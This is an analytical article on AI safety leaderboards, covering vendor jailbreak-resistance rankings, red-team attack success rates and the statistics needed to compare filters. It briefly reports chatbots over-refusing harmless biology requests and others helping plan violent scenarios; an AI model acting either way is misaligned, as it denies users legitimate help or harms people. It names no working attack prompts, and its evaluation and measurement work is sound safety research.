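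The judge missed the most successes in biology, which may also explain a little of the apparent strength there. Those misses can't explain all of it, because both Grok 4.5 and Gemini blocked most plain biological requests before the model answered.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed successes but say the comparison between vendors is still valid because error rates were similar across models. They cite the judge missing 24.7% of real successes for Gemini and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. The similar rates are reassuring, but the evidence is limited because Gemini is the only one of the four ranked models in the sample, and the others sampled are predecessors of the ranked models. FAR.AI also couldn't calculate a miss rate for Claude or GPT, because its reviewers in the end accepted none of the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as a real success.

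That last result is the stronger evidence for the ranking. If the judge had been overlooking many successful attacks on Claude and GPT, the reviewers should have found some. They first marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as successes that the judge had missed, but reversed all five in a second, blind review. The judge is an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, and some research suggests that models rate their own output too highly. But only a very large bias could hide attacks that work on three-quarters of all goals.

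### Six rankings of four vendors

If several testers use different methods and still rank models in the same order, the ranking is less likely to come from one tester's choices. HELM Safety and the index from F5 Labs, F5's research arm, are useful to compare because both covered some of the same models in late 2025.

The Future of Life Institute reproduced HELM Safety's scores as they stood in November 2025. The overall score averages five tests, including one for social bias and one for needless refusals.

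| Model | Average | HarmBench | Other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92–0.97 |

One test, HarmBench, determines most of the ranking and accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM sends the 400 harmful requests unmodified and uses its own judge, while the original benchmark combined them with 16 attack methods and used a different judge. The shared name is therefore misleading, because a HarmBench score from HELM and one from a paper that followed the original design measure different things.

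F5's index measures resistance to common jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In November 2025, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 95.86 and GPT-5 a score of 80.31. In the same month, HELM had GPT-5 narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 0.01.

The next table shows the order of the four vendors that appear in most rankings, using each vendor's flagship model where possible. F5 lists only the top ten models, so Google's places in the F5 rows are inferred from its absence from those lists and from F5's comments.

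| Ranking | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI (now SpaceXAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL, August–October 2025 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| F5, October 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| HELM Safety, November 2025 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| F5, April 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) | 3 | 4 |
| F5, August 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the agreement between two rankings into a number from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. If *d* is the difference between a vendor's two places and *n* is the number of vendors, then:

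ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Each of the four vendors moves by one place between HELM Safety and F5's October ranking, so the sum of *d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Two random orders of four vendors would agree at least this well about 21% of the time. Even a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 times, so a correlation between two rankings this short is weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

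Agreement among several testers is stronger evidence. HELM Safety, FAR.AI and F5 all rank Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two. Three random rankings would put the same pair on top only about 3% of the time. Newer results, including Gray Swan's from November 2026, also put OpenAI ahead of Google. *A Safety Report*, which tested models with images as well as text, found that GPT-5.2 responded safely to 97% of the attacks, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to about 60% on one set.

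The order within each pair is much less stable. Anthropic leads on F5's index, OpenAI leads on HELM Safety, and FAR.AI couldn't rank one above the other. Google and xAI have swapped places on F5's index. In April, F5 Labs scored xAI's Grok 4.20 at 89.61, ahead of every Google model, and said the improvement might be permanent or might come from a rewritten system prompt. By August, Grok 4.5 was last.

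Models rank differently when testers include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 was the best of their models at telling harmful biology requests from harmless ones, though it ranked seventh by how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at making this distinction than earlier Claude models. A laboratory choosing a research assistant could reasonably reverse the usual ranking.

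A vendor's good result with one model may not carry over to its other models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra ranked fifth on F5's index in August, just behind Claude Opus 5. In Gray Swan's November contest, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break.

### When the test changes and the model doesn't

Some of the changes in scores on F5's index come from the test itself. Anyone can download Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Alibaba can't alter a copy that F5 has already downloaded. The model's score should therefore stay about the same from month to month. The table shows how its score and those of three other models changed in 2026.

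| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 77.6 | 81.1 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.5 | 74.7 | 76.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.1 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 92.4 |

All four scores fell in June and had recovered by August. F5 occasionally adds new attacks to the index, so the simplest explanation is that it used harder ones in June and July. F5's commentary was probably wrong to describe the June fall as a decline in the Qwen models.

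The changes also affected the order of the models. Seven models appeared in F5's top ten in both May and June, and the correlation between their rankings in the two months was only 0.54. GPT-5.4 Mini rose from last of the seven to third. For the six models on both the July and August lists, the correlation was 0.94. HELM Safety and F5 therefore agree at least as closely as F5's own May and June rankings do.

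This explanation can't account for a change as large as Grok 4.3's, from the 16.25 F5 reported in July to the 70.28 F5 Labs (2026) gave in August. Qwen's score rose by only 12 points over the same month. Either the July attacks happened to exploit a particular weakness in Grok 4.3, or its maker changed the filters around it. A reader who wants to know whether a vendor has improved should look for a tester that ran the old and new models in the same month, with the same attacks.

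Combining different risks in one number creates a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages six tests. One measures resistance to jailbreaks, and another measures whether a model is overconfident about its answers to difficult questions. A vendor could improve its score on this index by making its model less overconfident, without changing its safety filter.

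### Testers with something to sell

Many of the testers also sell products related to their results. F5 announced its rankings in February 2026 together with two of its products, AI Guardrails and AI Red Team, and it uses AI Red Team to produce the scores. The networking and security company Cisco compares 15 models in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) and argues that popular benchmarks understate the danger of repeated attacks because they send only one message. The argument is sound, but it also helps sell security products.

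A security company benefits mainly from making AI models in general look vulnerable. It sells more protection if every score is low, and usually gains little from ranking one vendor above another. There is therefore more reason to doubt its absolute figures, such as the share of attacks that succeed, than its ranking of the vendors.

Partnerships with vendors are more likely to affect the order. Artificial Analysis' partners include NVIDIA, Microsoft and smaller model makers such as AI21 and Nous Research, but not Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or SpaceXAI. A partner that helps choose which harms to test can benefit without interfering with any score.

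Gray Swan appears on the same list of partners. It publishes a policy on its independence and withholds its test questions so that developers can't train on them. The public therefore can't check whether the questions are fair. Such checks matter more because Gray Swan offers paid evaluations to the companies it ranks and also ranks its own product. Its December changelog lists results for a version of an NVIDIA model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", after Gray Swan's own line of protected models.

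The critics of rankings also have a commercial interest. Chouldechova and all five of her co-authors work full time for Microsoft, which sells AI models and content filters. Microsoft did badly in some of the comparisons of moderation services, so it benefits if customers distrust them. But the paper's argument relies on algebra and published examples that anyone can check, and it criticises academic studies of jailbreaks, not the rankings in which Microsoft did badly. The argument also doesn't rule out tests that only show a failure is possible, such as GAO's, because those don't depend on comparing rates.

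## How many prompts a ranking needs

Suppose a tester sends 50 harmful prompts to each of two filters. Filter A blocks 45 (90%) and Filter B blocks 40 (80%). A leaderboard would rank A first, but the gap could be chance. Two filters that each block 85% of such prompts in the long run would differ by five or more blocked prompts about one time in five, purely because of which prompts the tester happened to send.

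To detect a ten-point difference reliably, the tester needs about 200 prompts per filter, or roughly half as many if both filters receive the same prompts. Comparing filters that rarely fail can take thousands.

### The range behind a percentage

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a score. If testers repeated a test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the filter's true blocking rate, meaning its rate over all prompts of that kind. For a filter that blocks a share *p* of *n* prompts, the Wilson interval is:

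[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. Filter A's interval is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or 78.6% to 95.7%. Filter B's is 67.0% to 88.8%. Both intervals include 85%, so the two filters could have the same true rate.

Overlap is only a rough guide, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. A direct test divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. Here the gap is 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require to call a difference statistically significant.

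Many testers use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which works badly for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a filter blocked all 50 prompts, the simple formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would give 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that, with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian equivalent.

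### From 50 prompts to 200

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. If two filters' true rates are 90% and 80%, a test with 50 prompts per filter has a power of only about 29%. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%.

With *n* prompts per filter, the standard error of the gap is √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/*n*), or √(0.25/*n*). The measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Chance can also make the measured gap smaller than the true one, and 80% power requires a further margin of 0.84 standard errors to allow for that. The true gap of 0.10 must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

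*n* = 2.80² × 0.25 / 0.10² = 196

The same calculation gives the numbers for other pairs of filters.

| True blocking rates | Prompts needed per filter |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 90% and 85% | About 680 |
| 90% and 88% | About 3,800 |
| 99.5% and 99% | About 4,700 |

Halving the gap between two filters' failure rates roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to tell them apart. In the last row, one filter fails twice as often as the other, but a tester would need thousands of prompts to notice. That row matters most for the leading chatbots, which refuse nearly all plain harmful requests.

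A tester who only wants to know whether one filter meets a fixed standard needs fewer prompts. Timm and colleagues calculate that 103 are enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, also with 80% power. This number is smaller because their 75% is a fixed threshold with no sampling error and because they test for a difference in only one direction.

### Sending both filters the same prompts

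The calculation so far assumes that each filter gets its own random set of prompts. If both get the same set, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt, and an unusually hard set no longer counts against only one of them. The table below uses invented numbers to show how two filters might handle the same 100 harmful prompts.

| | B blocks | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 78 | 12 |
| A misses | 2 | 8 |

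Filter A again blocks 90% and Filter B 80%. The filters agree on 86 prompts, which give no information about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 14 disagreements, of which A blocks 12 and B blocks 2. If the filters were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen only 1.3% of the time. A test that used only the two totals would give a probability of about 5%, which is the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

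If *d* is the share of prompts on which the filters disagree and *g* is the gap between their blocking rates, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

If two filters disagree on 14% of prompts and the gap between them is ten points, the ranking needs about 100 prompts. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 26% of prompts, and the formula would give the original 196. Pairing reduces the number needed only to the extent that the filters tend to make mistakes on the same prompts.

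AI models usually get many of the same questions right and wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests such as coding and mathematics problems. On many tests, when both models answered the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores was about the same as the variance of a single model's score. This is half the variance of an unpaired comparison, so half as many questions are needed. Safety filters may agree less often if, for instance, one reacts to keywords and the other to meaning, so a tester should first count the disagreements in a small trial.

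Smaller gaps still require many prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a paired comparison that needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

Pairing can't rescue the test with 50 prompts. At best for Filter A, all five prompts it missed were among the ten that Filter B missed. That leaves five disagreements, all in A's favour, and five tosses of a fair coin come up all heads or all tails 6.25% of the time. (A common shortcut for McNemar's test would call this result significant, but the shortcut is unreliable with so few disagreements.)

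The same reasoning applies to the test of three cloud platforms by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, in which Platform 3 blocked two more malicious prompts than Platform 2. Even if the two platforms disagreed on only two prompts, both in Platform 3's favour, chance would produce a split that one-sided half the time. The test therefore doesn't show which platform catches more attacks. But Platform 3's 125 extra false positives are too many to be explained by chance, whatever the pattern of disagreements.

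Readers usually can't run McNemar's test themselves, because it requires each filter's result on each prompt and most rankings include only totals. Miller recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores. This takes little work, since free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates paired comparisons.

### Seventy-two responses that count as fewer

All these formulas assume that each prompt is an independent draw. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's study of violent scenarios collected an average of 72 responses per chatbot, but these were about four responses to each of 18 scenarios. A chatbot that helps plan a school shooting will probably help again when the researchers reword the request, so the second response adds less information than a response in a new scenario would.

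Statisticians call such groups clusters. If *m* is the number of responses per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between responses in the same cluster, the effective sample size is:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The divisor is called the design effect. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5, so the 72 responses provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. The next table shows intervals for two of the study's results at several possible correlations. According to the news site DIGIT, ChatGPT assisted the user in 61% of its responses, and Claude refused in 68%. The intervals are approximate because Wilson's formula isn't designed for effective sample sizes.

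| Correlation within a scenario | Effective sample size | Claude's refusal rate (95% interval) | ChatGPT's assistance rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 57–78% | 50–72% |
| 0.2 | 45 | 53–80% | 47–74% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 50–82% | 43–77% |
| 1 | 18 | 45–85% | 39–80% |

The study's headline divides chatbots at 50%. If the correlation is 0.5 or more, even Claude's place on the safer side is uncertain.

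The correlation in this study is unknown, but Miller's figures for other tests suggest a plausible range. One test contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters made its standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.3 and means the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The same adjustment tripled the standard error of a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. The figures for a third test imply a correlation of only about 0.1.

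Collecting more responses to the same scenarios soon adds little. If responses to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, collecting 40 per scenario instead of four would raise the effective sample size from 29 to only 35. Doubling the number of scenarios and keeping four responses for each would raise it to 58, with a fifth as many responses in total.

A simple remedy is to treat each scenario as one observation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, estimating uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. To compare two chatbots in the CCDH study, researchers could average each one's responses within a scenario and count the scenarios in which each did better. If there were no ties, one chatbot would have to do better in at least 14 of the 18 scenarios for the difference to be statistically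 significant.

### When nothing gets through

A filter that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, which FAR.AI used for its lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude and GPT. After 50 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

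The table shows how many of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks became universal jailbreaks for each model, with Wilson intervals.

| Model | Successful attacks (of 1,000) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0–8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1–2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0–0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0–0.4% |

(Wilson's upper limit is slightly higher than the rule of three's because his interval also allows for errors in the other direction.)

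Grok's interval lies entirely above Gemini's, and Gemini's lies entirely above Claude's and GPT's. Every model faced the same attacks, so they can also be compared attack by attack, which gives stronger evidence. Eighteen attacks worked on Gemini but not on Claude, and none worked on Claude but not on Gemini. A fair coin flipped 18 times would land the same way every time in about one of every 131,000 such runs. Claude and GPT are tied, because no attack worked on one and not the other.

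However, the 1,000 attacks weren't independent. FAR.AI assembled them from 67 shared components and based each on one of 23 core strategies, so each strategy appears in about 43 attacks. If attacks with the same strategy had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect would be 5.2, and the 1,000 attacks would give only as much information as about 190 independent ones. Grok's interval would widen to 3.6–10.7% and Gemini's to 0.7–4.9%, and the two would overlap. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate against Claude and GPT would be 1.6%, and the lower bound on the cost of breaking them would fall from about $14,200 to roughly $2,700. Timm and colleagues correct for similar attacks when they estimate the cost of breaking Grok and Gemini, but they can't calculate that correction for a model on which no attack succeeded.

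Despite this objection, the expert's 500 attacks still support the order of the three groups: 385 worked on Grok, 231 on Gemini and none on Claude or GPT. Even if each of the 23 core strategies counted as a single observation, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors between Grok and Gemini, and 4.4 between Gemini and the top two. More attacks of the same kind would probably do little to separate Claude from GPT, because that requires attacks strong enough to break at least one of them.

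### Forty-five comparisons and ranges of rank

A ranking of ten vendors involves 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons between pairs. Suppose all ten filters are equally good and the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison. On average, just over two pairs will appear to differ, and the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 60%.

The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, the threshold for each is about 0.11%, so two filters must differ by 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. Telling 90% from 80% then takes about 420 prompts per filter instead of about 200, or about 220 instead of 100 with pairing. Holm's correction is a little less strict. It tests the most significant comparison at 5%/45, the next at 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first that fails.

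After the correction, a tester can give each vendor a range of ranks. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of vendors that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of vendors minus the number that are significantly worse. If no vendor in a group of ten is significantly better than Vendor X and four are significantly worse, X's range is 1 to 6.

The next table applies this method to FAR.AI's results, treating the requests and attacks as independent.

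| Model | Plain requests answered (of 360) | Range of ranks | Random attacks that worked (of 1,000) | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 1–3 | 0 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 1–3 | 0 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1–3 | 18 | 3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 4 | 63 | 4 |

On plain requests, Claude's perfect record doesn't separate it from two models that failed once each. The attacks separate Gemini from the top two.

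The width of the ranges also depends on what the tester counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on a knowledge test with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Each model's range shrank to a single rank when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but the ranges overlapped when they treated each subject as one observation, and three models could have ranked fourth.

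Both results are correct. The first ranks the models on these exact questions, while the second estimates how they would rank on new subjects. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it. A buyer choosing a filter usually needs the estimate for new subjects. If a safety test covers only five types of harm, its ranking may not hold for a sixth, however many prompts it uses per type.

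A very large test has the opposite problem. It can find statistically significant differences that are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and separating two models only if the gap is clearly larger than that. When a leaderboard adds results every month, each update is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops ranges that remain valid however often the tester updates them.

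### What current tests can detect

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, APIsec Research Labs, July 2026) examines whether eight widely used safety tests are large enough to tell two models apart. It calculates how often each test would detect the difference if one model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the other to 0.5%. The table shows the results for four of the eight tests.

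| Test | Prompts | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight reaches 80%, which would take 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 if the tester doesn't assume in advance which model is safer. The lowest and highest figures are the least relevant, because XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

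Kaur's calculation is also somewhat pessimistic, because it treats the two models' prompts as separate samples. If both models received the same prompts and the safer one failed only where the other did, about 1,300 prompts would be enough, which is still more than three times the size of HarmBench.

The same test can be large enough to rank some pairs of models but too small to rank others. HarmBench accounted for most of HELM Safety's ranking in November 2025, when GPT-5 scored 0.98 on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92. If we treat those scores as shares of 400 requests, the gap is nearly four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The gap between Llama 4 Maverick at 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.65 is about a third of one standard error, so those two are tied.

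Companies' own reports rarely give outsiders enough information for such calculations. Kaur reviewed nine documents that AI developers published about their models and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced an answer rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. That implies a rate between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were rated that way, so the rate per answer is unknown. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and most of the documents date from 2023 and 2024.

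### Where more prompts stop helping

The rarer the failure, the more prompts a test needs, and the number soon becomes impractical. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many prompts a filter must pass without failing. The second column gives the number at which a filter with the stated failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The third gives the number at which passing them all is ten-to-one evidence for a filter that fails half as often as the stated rate.

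| Failure rate | Less than 5% chance of passing by luck | Ten-to-one evidence for half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that a tester could realistically send at most 100,000 independent prompts. On that assumption, a test with no failures cannot provide even two-to-one evidence if the failure rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The limit is a judgement about budgets, and automation is making large tests cheaper. FAR.AI sent 60,000 prompts to each model in its first stage alone. But those prompts combined 1,500 attacks with 40 requests, so they were far from independent, and writing 100,000 really different prompts would be much harder than sending them.

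Kaur rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are worthless. If a model fails on none of AdvBench's 520 prompts, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Exactly one failure would be slightly stronger evidence between the two lower rates, favouring 0.1% by about 1.5 to 1.

For rare failures, a better attack provides more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a skilled team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team can't break a model, the evidence is 9 to 1 that the model is safe. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. If the team would also break the safe model 85% of the time, being unable to break a model is only 1.5 to 1 evidence that it is safe. These rates are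 invented, and a tester would have to estimate real ones by trying the same attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

The whole attempt also counts as one trial, even if the team sends hundreds of messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. A tester who wants a second trial has to start again with a different team.

Adding prompts doesn't correct a judge's errors either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined 141 answers to prompts from MLCommons' safety benchmark and found that 73% of the variance in the average score came from terms involving the choice of judge. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one judge and one wording. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by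 only another 5%.

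## Why repeating a test can give a different answer

A tester who sends the same prompts to the same product a month later may get a different score, even if the test contains many prompts. AI models choose their words partly at random, vendors change models and filters without announcing it, and a chatbot's website can behave differently from its API. Vendors also sometimes block prompts that researchers have published.

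Random variation mostly cancels out over a large test, but the other causes don't, and they can reverse a ranking. A ranking therefore strictly applies only to the interface the tester used and the time of the test.

### The same prompt, asked again

A language model picks each word from a list of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one, and at temperature zero it should always pick the most likely one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small downloadable models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got a mixture of verdicts, such as 15 refusals and five harmful answers. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still got mixed verdicts, partly because of tiny differences in the hardware's calculations and partly because the judge classifying the answers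 was inconsistent.

Verdicts were unstable mostly for prompts where the right response is unclear. They were unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted text but for none of those about self-harm. A test made up of borderline requests will therefore probably give less consistent results than one about nerve agents. Larsen's models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact rates may not apply to those.

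Commercial filters can also change their decisions when a test is repeated. In the audit of Tuteliq's API, Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 messages three times in one day, and 74 of them (3.2%) got a different decision in at least one run. Between the second and third runs, the filter stopped flagging 18 harmful messages and started flagging 22 others. These changes mostly cancelled out, so overall recall only rose from 90.2% to 90.5%. Recall changed more within single categories. For bullying in English, it fell from 89.1% to 85.7% between the first two runs, enough to swap two closely matched filters in a ranking.

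### When the model or the filter changes

Updates can change a model's score much more than chance does. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, put the same sensitive questions to the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. The more cautious model was therefore GPT-3.5 in March and GPT-4 in June. When the researchers used a known jailbreak, GPT-4 gave direct answers 78% of the time in March and 31% in June.

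Testers can reduce this problem by requesting a fixed version of a model, if the vendor offers one. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models and found that only five document a version customers can hold fixed. DeepSeek's label "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two companies flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes, and none of the seven with a consumer chatbot discloses exactly which version the chatbot is running. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one described in the company's safety report. These findings about disclosure don't show how often companies change their models.

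A safety filter's results can change even when the model inside it stays the same. The day after the main audit, Tuzhykov repeated the test on a new release of Tuteliq's API. The model was the same, but Tuteliq had changed the software that prepares requests for the model and interprets its output. On 443 messages that Tuzhykov sent exactly as before, recall rose from 90.0% to 97.3%. Recall on the same messages had differed by only about one point between two runs of the old release. Tuteliq gives every release its own identifier, so Tuzhykov could see that something had changed, which people testing a chatbot often can't.

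Some changes in a model's answers are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before Anthropic found them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Results from tests of that model during those weeks may partly reflect the bugs.

An announced upgrade can also make a model more or less safe. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares two generations of commercial models on the same 726 adversarial prompts. Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models than on their predecessors, and slightly less often on the newer Qwen and Pixtral models. Claude was still the safest family and Pixtral the most vulnerable.

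### How Perspective changed old rankings

A ranking can also change because the tool that scores the answers has changed. The best-documented case is Perspective, a tool for detecting toxic text that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers and announced only some of the updates. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring a widely used collection of about 100,000 prompts that Perspective had first scored in 2020. The number of prompts Perspective rated as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%.

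Researchers then rescored stored answers from the 37 models in HELM, the broader Stanford benchmark that came before HELM Safety. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. HELM, then only about six months old, had kept each model's original score, so it was comparing scores from different versions of Perspective. The least toxic models barely moved, so the top few places were still fairly reliable.

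Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will shut down after 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old answers with it or score a new model the same way as those already in a Perspective-based ranking. Comparisons in which researchers scored every model at about the same time will still be usable, but those that combined scores from different years will be very hard to check or repair.

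The archive that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues released will only partly help. It covers 77 datasets, but researchers can't use it to score new text or recover what earlier versions of Perspective returned. It also leaves out the texts, so researchers have to get them from the original datasets, and some posts may have disappeared. Moving to OpenAI's free moderation service could recreate the problem, because OpenAI offers it under a single "latest" label and can change the model behind that label.

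### Through the API or the website

Many large tests use the API because it is easy to automate, but most people use a chatbot through its website or app. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), published in *Free and Open Communications on the Internet* (FOCI), tested whether the API and the website give the same answers. The researchers wrote 100 statements about sensitive topics, including religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, violence and drugs. During one week in October 2025, they sent each statement to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the website.

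Two of the researchers decided together which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more filtered or restricted. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the same pairs separately. The table shows how many of the 100 statements each judge rated as more moderated on one interface than on the other. Each judge rated the rest as showing no difference or no moderation.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
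|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges found the websites stricter overall, but they disagreed about how much. By the human count, the gap was two statements for each chatbot, which could easily be chance. If the two interfaces were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would still come up about 12% of the time. Only Claude Haiku's verdicts showed a gap too large to attribute to chance, and its verdicts on ChatGPT matched the human ones for just 14% of statements, barely better than guessing.

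The researchers also used a classifier that labelled each answer separately as moderated or not. It labelled 86% of answers from ChatGPT's website as moderated, compared with 26% from its API. For Gemini, the API had the higher share, at 89% compared with 78% for the website. The study's conclusion that websites are consistently stricter is therefore too strong.

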